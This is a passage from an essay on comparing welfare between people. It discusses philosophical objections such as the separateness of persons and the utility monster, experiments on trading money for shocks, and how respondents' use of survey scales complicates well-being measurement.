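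Riis and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a change in scale use, but they doubt that it explains the gap. In earlier work, some of them had found that healthy people and patients disagreed more when the points on the scale had precise definitions. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) later designed a test for changed scale use with people who had lung disease or diabetes, and report in *Are they really that happy?* that it ruled out this explanation.

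The patients' high estimate for a healthy life fits both explanations. They may not realise how far they have adapted, or they may have lowered their standards, in which case they would be right to give good health a higher number than healthy people do. The size of the healthy group's error is more informative. For scale use alone to explain it, patients would have to describe as pleasant, on average, a life that healthy people would describe as unpleasant. The same change in scale use would also have to affect the separate questions about nine emotions, such as happiness, frustration and worry, on which the groups didn't differ significantly either. Adaptation therefore probably explains most of the gap. A smaller change in scale use could still hide a real difference in mood, since comparing 0.70 with 0.83 assumes that both groups have the same reporting function, meaning that they turn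 feelings into numbers in the same way.

Mistakes like these would matter a great deal for Harsanyi's impartial observer. An observer who imagined dialysis as the healthy participants did would overestimate how much a cure would improve patients' moods, and might fund a cure when the same money would relieve more misery if spent on treating depression. But Riis and colleagues point out that people also value achievement, meaning and identity, and may fear illness because of what it does to these. A patient whose mood is as good as a healthy person's could still strongly prefer to be healthy. A desire theorist, unlike a hedonist, would count that preference as a reason to think the patient is worse off.

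## Whether another's harm can count as one's own

Suppose we had solved the problem of comparison and knew that an hour at the dentist would hurt Ann exactly as much as it would hurt Bob. That wouldn't establish any of three separate claims: that their pains give everyone equally strong reasons to act, that one may be traded for the other, or that Ann should regard Bob's pain as the same harm as her own.

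Debts work in a similar way. If Ann and Bob each owe a shop £100, their debts are equal. But a friend who promised to help Ann has a stronger reason to pay her debt than Bob's. The shop may not take Ann's money to settle Bob's account, and once she has paid her debt, he still owes £100.

Pain may be different from debt, but anyone who thinks so needs an argument beyond measurement. An egoist believes that only his own pain gives him a reason to act. He may be wrong, but he could still know exactly how much Bob's tooth hurts. A nurse with two patients in equal pain may have equal reason to help either, but it doesn't follow that she may hurt one to spare the other slightly more pain. And if Ann's and Bob's pains were the same harm, relieving his would automatically relieve hers. Even if she suffers out of sympathy whenever he does, there are two pains, and she could end hers by forgetting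 about him.

### The separateness of persons

Going to the dentist is unpleasant, but it makes sense if it prevents a worse toothache later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from a website about utilitarianism, uses this example to explain that utilitarians accept such trades between lives as well as within one. For them, an hour of pain for Ann is worthwhile if it saves Bob from something worse. In 1971 John Rawls objected that this treats a whole society as if it were one person. Later relief can compensate Ann for her pain because both are part of her life, but she isn't compensated if the relief goes to Bob, however much he benefits.

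Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974. *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes his complaint that using a person for someone else's benefit does too little to "respect and take account of the fact that he is a separate person". But Rawls gave priority to the worst off, even at a cost to people above them, while Nozick held that people have rights that nobody may violate for a greater total, and that taxing Ann's earnings to help Bob violates hers. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the disagreement to different views about which aspects of being a person matter morally.

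The fact that people are separate, which hardly anyone denies, doesn't by itself support any particular moral theory. The dissertation *The Separateness of Persons* argues that the idea can neither undermine utilitarianism nor support rights. This seems right unless we add a moral premise, such as that nobody should bear a loss without compensation. But that premise would forbid taking a pound from a millionaire to save a stranger's life, and Rawls's own theory doesn't satisfy it.

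Utilitarians reply that they have not overlooked the boundary between people. R. M. Hare, whom *Sacrifice and separate persons* also quotes, argued that having equal concern for everyone just means giving equal weight to their interests, as a prudent person does with her own present and future interests. Nozick also objected that no "social entity" gains when one person suffers for another. An essay in the collection *Reading Nozick* (1981) answers that it is enough to believe, as most people do, that harm to ten people is worse than a similar harm to one, and that this doesn't require believing in a social entity. On this view, Ann's loss is real and uncompensated but may still be justified.

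Hare's argument is less convincing if equal concern can take other forms. A mother who cares equally about her two children might help the worse-off child first, even if the other would gain slightly more. She would be giving their interests unequal weight, but it would be odd to say she cares less about one of them.

Derek Parfit weakened the contrast by questioning the unity of a single life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that Ann at seventy is the same person as Ann at twenty because a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them. He held that these connections come in degrees and that there is no deeper fact about identity. If he is right, the boundary between Ann and Bob matters less than we thought. Parfit concluded that it is more plausible to care about how much harm there is than about who bears it.

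One could accept all this and still conclude the opposite. Perhaps a young woman who ruins her health is doing something like harming another person, so we should be more cautious about trades within a life, not more relaxed about trades between lives. Ann at twenty may also be only weakly connected to Ann at seventy, but she has no such connections to Bob.

### Consent

Consent matters as well as compensation. Ann may accept a small risk of a broken leg for the pleasure of rock climbing, but she may not force Bob to climb, even if he would enjoy it just as much and face the same risk. Although he would get the pleasure as well as the risk, he hasn't agreed to it. Conversely, Bob may give Ann a kidney even if nothing ever makes up for his loss, because he has chosen to.

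A utilitarian can explain much of why consent matters. People usually know better than others which risks are worth taking for them, and they resent coercion, so a rule that requires consent tends to have good results. This explanation is weaker if Ann takes Bob on a climb without his consent, knowing that he will enjoy it, come down safely and be grateful. Many people would still say that she wronged him. But we can't require consent for every risk, because then nobody could drive past a pedestrian. To decide which risks people may impose on others, we still have to compare the size of the risks and benefits.

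People seem to be more careful with a stranger's pain. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, participants chose a sure option over a gamble more often when the pain was a stranger's than when it was their own or their partner's. They may have been respecting the stranger's right to choose, or they may have been unsure how bad the worst outcome would be for someone they didn't know.

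### The utility monster

Nozick also asked what would follow if utilitarians could make every comparison of welfare they need. He imagined a utility monster, a being who gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose.

A much milder utility monster is enough to make the point. Suppose five people have five loaves. Four of them would each get 10 units of welfare from a first loaf and less from a second. The fifth gets 11 units from every loaf he eats. If everyone gets one loaf, the total is 51. If the fifth person eats all five, the total is 55, and the other four starve. A utilitarian who accepts these figures has to give him all the bread.

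Nozick asks what we should do if the figures are correct. We could doubt them for the same reason we doubted Jevons's man who is a thousand times more sensitive than others, but that wouldn't answer Nozick's question. Rescaling everyone's welfare to the same range doesn't answer it either, since the monster would still enjoy the bread just as much.

Parfit replied that we can't imagine a life millions of times better than ours, so our reactions to Nozick's monster are unreliable. This is a good reply to the extreme version. In the bread example, though, the monster ends up only five and a half times as well off as someone with one loaf, and taking the last loaf from a starving person to feed him still seems wrong. Some utilitarians would accept this result. Others may prefer to give extra weight to the worst off, which they can do while accepting that the monster gains more.

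Nobody objects in the same way when the man with the crushed hand gets the morphine, although he too is chosen because he would gain the most. He is in agony without it, while the monster has already eaten.

### Urgency and strength of preference

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people subjective if it relies solely on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He argues that we seem to use an objective standard in moral arguments, because a subjective one gives very counterintuitive results about whose claims are most urgent. In his best-known example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to other people's help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

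If Scanlon is right, how we should compare two people depends on why we are comparing them. A friend choosing a present for this man could sensibly buy him a block of marble, while a welfare office should offer him food. Neither Ann nor Bob urgently needs to hear Mozart, so someone giving away a concert ticket can compare their enjoyment or preferences. If one of them needed to sell the ticket to pay for medicine, that need could matter more than who loves music.

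Critics of utilitarianism also need interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Scanlon points out that Rawls's argument relies on them, and that they are central to any moral theory that doesn't start from rights and take them as needing no defence. Someone who says that we may not sacrifice Ann's life to cure Bob's headache, but may delay Ann by a minute to save Bob's life, is comparing what each stands to lose.

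Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, if we say that food matters more than a monument because people have a stronger claim to it, we can't then explain the stronger claim by saying that food matters more. A desire theorist can also accept Scanlon's verdict about the monument without changing her theory of welfare. She can say the monument would make the man's life go better by his own standards, but that others don't owe it to him.

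### Griffin's case against tastes

In *Contra el modelo del gusto*, the Spanish version of his *Against the taste model* (1991), Griffin questions whether wanting something is enough to make it good for a person. On what he calls the taste model, things are valuable because we desire them, whereas on the perception model we desire them because we judge them to be valuable. Griffin rejects the taste model but doesn't fully accept the perception model, because he thinks that recognising something as valuable already involves some motivation to pursue it.

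Griffin grants that the taste model works fairly well for someone who prefers pears to apples, since that person has nothing to be wrong about. It works badly for a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns, an example from Rawls. The man knows that nobody needs the results and that he is bored, and he makes no mistake in logic. Getting what he wants may relieve some tension, but it is hard to see how else it makes his life better.

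Griffin contrasts this with what he calls accomplishment, which is achieving something that gives a life weight or substance, so swallowing a record number of goldfish doesn't count. He thinks accomplishment is valuable for everyone, even if some people have good reasons not to pursue it because the effort would make them too anxious. In his view, unlike someone who dislikes pears, someone who sees no value at all in accomplishment has failed to understand something.

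On the taste model, we have to measure the strength of each person's desires and then translate one person's measurements into another's. But it isn't clear what "strength" should mean. Suppose Bob passionately demands the last slice of cake, while Ann, whose parents taught her restraint, says that she wouldn't mind it. Griffin argues that how intensely people feel such desires depends largely on their upbringing and is a poor guide to how much they will benefit. He argues that how much a desire motivates someone is also a poor guide, since people often go after things that leave them worse off.

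Griffin's alternative starts from a list of what makes any human life good: accomplishment, the elements of a properly human existence (such as autonomy and liberty), understanding, enjoyment, and close personal relationships. We combine this list with general knowledge of human nature and information about the people concerned. To compare Socrates, who struggles to understand the world and often fails, with a fool who enjoys each day as it comes, we ask how much of what is good in human life each of them achieves. We don't need to imagine being either of them or ask whose life we would rather have. He thinks there is then no gap to bridge between two private scales, because when we say that one person has "much" of something and another has "less", we are already using a scale for human beings in general.

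This is a plausible account of how people judge that one life has gone much better than another, but it is less helpful with the concert ticket. Enjoyment is on Griffin's list, and he says that to compare how much two people enjoy wine, we need to know how well each can tell wines apart and how great each one's capacity for enjoyment is. We can test how well they tell wines apart with a blind tasting, but learning about their capacity for enjoyment requires assumptions about how feelings show in behaviour. There is also no agreed rate at which a lack of enjoyment offsets accomplishment, although Griffin thinks we learn the relative importance of such things from experience.

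He accepts that his comparisons aren't empirical in the narrow sense many social scientists want, and that citizens of a free society will disagree about what makes a life good. Like Scanlon, he therefore thinks different purposes call for different standards. Someone choosing a present needs to know the recipient's tastes, and a parent may know that one of her children would waste a gift of money. A government can't know its citizens that well, so it should generally compare them by things they all value.

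### Trading money for electric shocks

Researchers can test how much weight people actually give to another's harm, though philosophers disagree about how much they should give it. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had people trade money against electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger.

The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, a press release, describes the design. The researchers randomly divided 160 adults into deciders and receivers, who didn't know whom they were paired with. They adjusted the shocks to each person's own pain threshold, so that they were mildly painful but bearable. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money,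 but in half of the choices the receiver got the shocks. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. These were the average prices:

| | Shocks to the decider | Shocks to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add one shock | 30p | 50p |

Crockett and her colleagues call this pattern hyperaltruism. Deciders would still hurt someone for enough money. In the example, three more shocks bring another £5, about £1.67 each, so a decider with average prices would take the extra money whoever got the shocks. On average, the same people gave only 20% of their winnings to charity.

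The researchers described the choices with a mathematical model. Leaving out a factor for people's dislike of losses, the value of switching to the more painful option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ, a number between 0 and 1, is the decider's aversion to harm. If we measure money in pounds, a decider with a κ of 0.2 is indifferent at 25p per shock, and one with a κ of 1/3 is indifferent at 50p. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that the model that best described the choices had separate values of κ for harm to oneself and harm to others. Designers can put similar weights into an artificial agent by hand, but here the researchers estimated them from behaviour.

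Later experiments have often but not always found the same effect. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, repeated the task with two placebo groups of 46 and 43 people. On average, they paid 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves, and the difference in harm aversion was statistically significant in both groups, though not by a wide margin. In an online version with imaginary shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found that people chose fewer shocks and less money 46% of the time when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% of the time when they were for themselves. But in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, the effect disappeared when people could accept shocks to avoid losing money instead of to gain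 it.

The effect also seems less common when people simply divide shocks between themselves and someone else. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, 15 of 47 participants kept more than half of the shocks, whereas more than half of those in the earlier trading task had favoured the stranger. One suggested explanation is that people particularly dislike profiting from another person's pain.

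Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, varied who got the money as well as who got the shock. When the money would go to them, the 63 participants accepted fewer offers if a stranger would get the shock than if they would get it themselves, as expected from the original study. But they accepted the fewest offers when they would get the shock and the stranger would get the money. They seem to have cared a lot about the stranger's pain and much less about the stranger's income, so we couldn't describe their choices by multiplying everything that happens to the stranger by a single factor.

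If someone would give up 40p to spare a stranger a shock but only 20p to spare themselves one, it doesn't follow that the stranger's shock hurts twice as much. Suppose Ann and Bob are strangers and each would give up these amounts. If the amounts measured pain, Bob's shocks would be twice as painful as Ann's and Ann's would be twice as painful as Bob's, which is impossible.

The amount people will pay to avoid pain can also change when the pain apparently doesn't. In the 2015 study, people who had taken citalopram, an antidepressant, were willing to pay 60p to avoid a shock to themselves, compared with 35p in the placebo group. To spare someone else a shock, they were willing to pay 73p, compared with 44p in the placebo group. Crockett and colleagues found no effect of the drug on pain thresholds, which suggests that it didn't change how much the shocks hurt.

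People may pay more to protect strangers than themselves because they are unsure how much the shocks would hurt someone else. A decider has some idea of how bad twenty shocks would be for her, but the stranger might find them unbearable, so she is more cautious. Deciders who more strongly preferred to spare the stranger also tended to take longer over choices that affected the stranger, which fits this explanation. Consent may matter too, since the stranger has agreed to take part but has no say in which shocks the decider chooses. Both explanations could hold even if the stranger feels no more pain than the decider would.

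The method also assumes, without testing, that the shocks are equally painful. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used whatever current a participant rated at about 7 on a scale where 8 meant "extremely painful". This makes the shocks equal only if one person's 7 is as painful as another's. The 50 participants could reduce the number of shocks by squeezing a handle hard, and they were about as willing to do so for another person as for themselves. The other person was working with the researchers and never received a shock, so the participants' effort for that person shows how they weighed pain they only believed was real.

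## What people report about their own welfare

Robbins thought it was useless to ask two people which of them gets more satisfaction, since each might claim to. Survey researchers avoid this problem by asking each person only about their own life. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10. Another is the Cantril ladder, which asks people to place their life between the worst possible for them (0) and the best (10). If Ann answers 6 and Bob answers 8, we can conclude that Bob is better off by 2 points only if both use the scale in the same way.

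A hedonist might prefer to ask people how they feel from moment to moment, since someone can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure. But we would still need to know how Ann and Bob choose their numbers.

### Shift and stretch

A person's reporting function turns their inner state into an answer on the scale. Researchers who treat answers as amounts of welfare make three assumptions about this function: equal steps between answers stand for equal differences in the person's state (linearity), the same answer stands for the same state in different people (comparability), and the same answer stands for the same state in one person at different times (stability).

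To see how comparability can fail while the other two hold, suppose that everyone's answers follow the equation

report = shift + stretch × state.

Ann has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, so she reports her state exactly. Bob has a shift of 2 and a stretch of 0.5, so he reports 2 plus half his state. If her state is 6 and his is 8, they both answer 6. If both states then improve by 2, she answers 8 and he answers 7. A researcher would conclude that they started out equally well off and that Ann gained twice as much as Bob. In fact, Bob started out better off and they gained the same amount, even though each of them spaces their answers evenly. Bob's error also depends on how well off he is. His answer is correct at a state of 4, too low above that and too high below it.

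If Bob's stretch were 1 and only his shift differed from Ann's, comparing their answers would give the right gains but the wrong levels. Economists who survey the same people over several years therefore often compare each person only with their own earlier answers. This removes the shift if it stays the same, but not the stretch. If Bob's shift fell from 2 to 1, he would answer 5 instead of 6 without being any worse off. The study of dialysis patients faced this problem, since the patients' good moods could have reflected either adaptation or a new way of using the scale.

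Linearity can fail even when everyone uses the scale in the same way. Perhaps it takes a much bigger improvement in welfare to get anyone from 9 to 10 than from 5 to 6. Someone who answers 6 would still be better off than someone who answers 5, but we couldn't say that Ann's rise from 5 to 6 makes up for Bob's fall from 10 to 9.

### Questions with the same answer for everyone

We can't work out Bob's shift and stretch from his answers about his life, because a 6 could be due either to his life or to how he uses numbers. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine of the 18 questions were visual, such as rating the darkness of a grey circle from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). The other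 nine described a situation, such as having a good or a poor memory, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 3,358 who passed their quality checks. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population. Each participant also answered 33 questions about their own welfare on the same scale from 0 to 100.

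To estimate a person's shift and stretch, the researchers compare their ratings with everyone else's. Suppose the average ratings of three circles are 30, 50 and 80, and Bob's ratings are 35, 45 and 60. Each of his ratings is 20 plus half the average, so his shift is 20 and his stretch is 0.5. Real ratings don't fall exactly on a line, so Benjamin and colleagues find the line that best fits each person's 18 ratings. They then measure the shift at an average rating of about 60 instead of at 0, because this makes shift and stretch uncorrelated. Bob's shift is then −10, because he would give 50 to a circle with an average rating of 60.

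People differed a lot in how they used the scale. The standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points, and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so Bob would be towards one end of the range but not extraordinary. Eighteen questions are too few to measure any one person's scale use well. The typical error in a person's estimated stretch was 0.27, while the standard deviation of the estimates across people was only 0.38. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, correlations and measures of inequality, but not individual answers. Someone deciding between Ann and Bob would have to ask them many more questions.

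The correction barely affected how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the corresponding results for anxiety. This is because scale use varied much less around the average answer for life satisfaction than around the average answer for anxiety. Many social groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions whose average rating was near 70, but their ratings diverged when the average was near 55. Removing random errors and differences in scale use also greatly reduced measured inequality, with the variance of people's welfare falling by more than half.

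Benjamin and colleagues also tested how stable stretch and shift are by questioning people again after a median of seven weeks. Nearly 90% of the variance in stretch persisted, but only about half of the variance in shift. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones may therefore remove less of the problem than economists have hoped.

The method's weak point is its assumption that people use numbers for their own lives as they do, on average, for the calibration questions. People who gave the visual questions high ratings tended to rate their own lives highly too, but the correlation was only 0.12. Real differences in welfare would weaken the correlation even if scale use carried over perfectly, so this result doesn't refute the assumption, but it doesn't support it much either. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, perhaps because they are more like questions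 about one's own life. But people may also have filled in missing details from their own lives, in which case they were not all rating the same thing. Questions that make it more certain that everyone is rating the same thing seem to be less like rating one's own feelings.

Some evidence suggests that scale use carries over between subjects. The correction brought people's 0-to-100 ratings of their own height closer to the heights they gave in ordinary units. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all their calibration questions. The rest depends on the subject, and we can't tell from Bob's ratings of circles whether he uses numbers differently for anxiety. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), which collects two very favourable reviews of the paper, calls it an interim version. The Unjournal expects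 the revision to include data from a second survey panel, the Understanding America Study.

### Reversing a result by relabelling the answers

Calibration questions deal with differences between people. Linearity, meaning that people space their answers evenly, needs separate evidence. Fabian and colleagues (2024) explain why a finding that economists long relied on is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. In 2004 Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that it made little difference whether one treated life satisfaction as an amount or only as a ranking, but the two methods agree partly because they share an assumption. The usual statistical method for rankings assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve. If people's answers also follow a bell curve, this amounts to assuming that they space their answers evenly.

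In 2019 Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged the assumption by showing that virtually any finding from these scales can be reversed by giving the answers new values without changing their order. Suppose two people who have taken up gardening answer 4 and 9, while two people who haven't both answer 6. If the steps on the scale are equal, the gardeners' average is higher, at 6.5 against 6. But if going from 4 to 6 represents a larger difference than going from 6 to 9, the gardeners' average is lower. For example, if we count the 9 as a 7 and leave the 4 and the 6 unchanged, the gardeners average 5.5.

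In general, the difference between the two groups' averages is

g₀D₀ + g₁D₁ + … + g₉D₉,

where gₖ is the size of the step from answer k to answer k + 1, and Dₖ is the share of gardeners who answer above k minus the share of the others who do. In the example, D is −½ for the steps from 4 to 6, ½ for the steps from 6 to 9, and 0 for the rest. Relabelling changes the sizes of the steps but not the D's. So if no D is negative and some are positive, as when the gardeners answer 6 and 9, relabelling can't put the gardeners behind.

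Bond and Lang also argued that even if the steps are equal, people who give the same answer can differ. If the gardeners who answer 6 are nearly at 7 and the others who answer 6 are barely above 5, the survey doesn't record the difference between them, and such differences could outweigh the ones it does record.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, accept that reversals are possible and ask how strangely people would have to use the scale to produce them. They think the second argument matters little in practice, because asking for life satisfaction on a continuous scale gave almost the same results as asking for whole numbers. For the first, they measure how uneven the steps are by

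C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation.

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. The gardening result is very fragile, since a C of about 0.05 is enough to reverse it.

In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to measure how uneven the steps are. After answering the life-satisfaction question, people arranged the numbers between 0 and 10 along a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The numbers started in random positions so that people couldn't simply accept an even spacing. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on whom the researchers included and how they corrected for careless answers. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing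 people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave somewhat lower figures.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this only mildly uneven, but C would be only 0.2 even if five of the ten steps were four times as large as the other five. People who arrange numbers on a line may also be showing what they think about numbers rather than how they chose their answer a minute earlier. However, people seem to depart from equal steps in different ways, and these differences should partly cancel out in an average. The reversal test relabels everyone's answers in the same way, so using a C of 0.2 may make it stricter than the survey justifies.

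People with more education spaced the numbers slightly more evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that this fits what Fabian and colleagues found in cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people how they arrived at an answer. But education and the other characteristics in the survey together explained less than 6% of the variation in C.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on life satisfaction and similar measures in leading economics journals. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling. With a C of at most 0.20, the figure was about 25%, and most of these estimates were for background variables that the original papers hardly discussed. Almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers did discuss were reversible at that level. So unemployment does seem to go with lower satisfaction, even if the steps aren't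 exactly equal.

The sizes of effects are much less secure, and a unit comparison depends on them. If the steps on the scale are equal, American data from 1.2 million people imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing a C of 0.20 gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. A government would need this exchange rate to weigh the harm of losing a job against the cost to taxpayers of preventing it. It would have only a rough range even if everyone used the scale in the same way, as Kaiser and Lepinteur assume for the test.

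### Rounding to 0, 5 and 10

Relabelling at least keeps the answers in order, but it can't correct a wrong order caused by rounding. If Ann's state is 6 and she answers 6, while Bob's is 7 and he rounds it to 5, their answers wrongly place Bob below Ann. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many people simplify the scale by using only 0, 5 and 10, and that people with less education do so more often. In *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), an earlier version of the study, the peaks at these numbers shrink steadily as education rises, leaving only a slight excess at 0 among the most educated.

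Rounding can bias comparisons between groups. In a country where most people are at 8 or 9, those who round will answer 10. If less educated people round more, their average will be too high, and education will seem less beneficial than it is. Barrington-Leigh argues that this helps explain why earlier studies that adjusted for income found that education had little or even a negative effect on life satisfaction. He also concludes that economists have underestimated how much income contributes to life satisfaction.

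In *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, Barrington-Leigh (2026) estimated how rounding affects measured inequality, using ladder answers from 300,137 people in 135 countries. His model gives each person a probability of rounding to the nearest of three numbers and infers what the answers would have been without rounding. Rounding had increased the measured standard deviation in 133 of the countries, by a median of 0.09 points. Because the error nearly always went in the same direction, the ranking of countries by inequality hardly changed. The share of people who round varies from about 10% to 60% across countries, according to *Animation 3*, an online demonstration of the problem.

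The correction for rounding assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so it can't be used to defend linearity. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no sign in their own survey that people use the numbers out of order. But people may still round. Bob could arrange all eleven numbers correctly on a line and still answer 5 because it is easier than deciding between 6 and 7.

### Why people might use the scale alike

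Respondents have a reason to use the scale as others do, instead of each following a private habit. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation normally try to make themselves understood. Nobody tells Bob what a 7 means, so if he wants the researcher to understand his 7, he has to guess how other people would use it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied similar problems, where people have to coordinate without communicating. For example, two people who must meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place will probably head for an obvious landmark.

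The obvious way for people to use a scale from 0 to 10 is to treat the steps as equal and the endpoints as the worst and best that people can realistically experience. A 10 would then mean being as happy as anyone actually gets, not as happy as one can imagine being. If everyone used the scale this way, their answers would be comparable in both levels and units.

The evidence that people use roughly equal steps is fairly good. Besides their own survey, Kaiser and Lepinteur cite Andrew Oswald's 2008 finding that reporting seems close to linear, and a later study by Kaiser and Oswald in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted nearly linearly whether they would quit. If people had used very uneven steps, a one-point drop would probably have mattered much more in some parts of the scale than in others.

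But Ann and Bob also use equal steps in the shift-and-stretch example, and their answers still aren't comparable. The argument also requires shared endpoints, for which there is less evidence. Everyone in Benjamin and colleagues' survey saw the same labels at the ends of the scale, but their stretches varied widely. The Cantril ladder makes shared endpoints less likely, because it refers to the best possible life "for you". A woman with a severe disability might answer 8 because her life is close to the best she thinks she can have.

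A defender of the surveys could reply that large groups may be comparable even if Ann and Bob are not, because people try to use the same scale but err in different directions. Benjamin and colleagues found that demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in shift and 14% in stretch. If shift were unrelated to group membership, the average shift of 1,000 people would usually be within half a point of the population average on a 100-point scale. Differences in stretch would also average out if people with a larger stretch weren't systematically better or worse off. This seems a reasonable defence of many comparisons between groups in one country.

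Comparisons between countries are harder to defend. The World Happiness Report ranks nearly 160 countries by their average ladder answers in the Gallup World Poll. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares those answers with two other international surveys. In Gallup's data, ranking countries by life satisfaction gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the ladder (correlation 0.92). In the Global Flourishing Study, where the same people in 22 countries answered both questions, the correlation is only 0.59. Egypt ranks near the top on life satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder.

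The same question about life satisfaction can get very different answers in different surveys. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup poll. Differences in how people in each country understand "satisfied" would not alone explain this gap, because a country should still get roughly the same result whenever the question is asked. The study also considers question order and rapid change within countries, and finds that neither explains the pattern in any simple way. Research on what makes people more or less satisfied seems more reliable than the rankings, perhaps partly because researchers can estimate how much unemployment lowers satisfaction within each country without assuming that a 7 means the same in Egypt as in Denmark.

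### What a shared scale would prove

Suppose Ann and Bob used the scale in exactly the same way, with the same endpoints, equal steps and no rounding. If both answered 8, whether they were equally well off would still depend on what a 10 stands for.

If 10 means the most satisfied that Bob himself could be, his 8 shows only where he is in his own range. Someone who felt everything ten times as strongly as Ann could use the scale in the same way and give the same answers as she does. Adding up such answers would be similar to applying the equal-ranges rule, so Hausman's complaint about apathetic and passionate people would apply again.

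If 10 means the most satisfied that anybody could be, Bob has to know how his best moments compare with other people's, which he has never experienced. He can observe their faces and hear what they say, but List argued that such evidence does not settle the comparison. The researcher hoped to learn from Bob's answer how he compares with others, but Bob had to make that comparison himself to answer. Having learned words such as "agony" from the people around him does not help, because he would have learned to use them for the same injuries however strongly he felt them.

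Calibration questions can't solve this problem. Ann and Bob can both see the circle they rate, but Ann can't see Bob's contentment. Benjamin and colleagues translate Bob's answer into what the average respondent would report in his state. They call the result "common-scale" welfare rather than true welfare. The translation assumes that other people could be in the same state as Bob. We made a similar assumption in the shift and stretch example when we gave Ann a state of 6 and Bob a state of 8, as if we already had a unit for both.

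If Ann and Bob used numbers the same way, we could at least rule out that his 8 is higher than her 6 only because he gives higher numbers for the same feelings. We would still have to assume, as the nurse did when she gave out the morphine, that people with similar bodies feel similar things in similar circumstances. Testing that assumption would require evidence about the strength of people's feelings that doesn't depend on the numbers they choose.

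## Evidence from brains, bodies and other species

Brain measurements might show how strongly people feel, even if the numbers they choose can't. Robbins dismissed blood tests, but he was writing long before researchers could image brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Researchers can use it to see which parts of the brain respond, and how much, when someone wins money or touches something hot. One of these responses might make it possible to place different people's feelings on a common scale.

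The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is funding research to build such a scale. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023) says that people think a gift of 10,000 yen pleases a poor person more than a rich one, but that there is no scientific method for comparing the two pleasures. The researchers want to combine several bodily measures into one, and eventually to estimate utility from camera images so that cities can use the estimates to judge transport policies. A later JST report states that brain scans from a large American study of children show the "marginal utility of money" falling as income rises.

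This is the premise that Robbins said nobody could test. He would ask how the researchers know that a weaker response means less satisfaction. As with surveys, individual differences in how strongly brains respond should average out across large groups, but only if they are unrelated to income, and they may not be. The brain's responses to rewards seem to adjust to what other rewards are available, much as our eyes adjust to bright light. A small prize might therefore produce a weaker response in a child who is used to larger ones. We can't tell from the scan whether the child also enjoys the prize less or whether only the signal has adjusted.

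### One scale within one brain

People often have to choose between things that have little in common, such as seeing a film and playing tennis. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the popular explanation that the brain represents how good or bad each option is as a single quantity and then compares the quantities.

Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, looked for a common scale in the brain by having hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for different kinds of reward. Their 2012 review, *The root of all value*, includes a test for whether a brain region uses such a scale. The region should respond equally to two rewards that a person finds equally desirable. If Bob is thirsty and indifferent between a glass of water and £2, a region that represents value in general should respond as strongly to the water as to the money, whereas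 a region that represents only the value of drinks should not.

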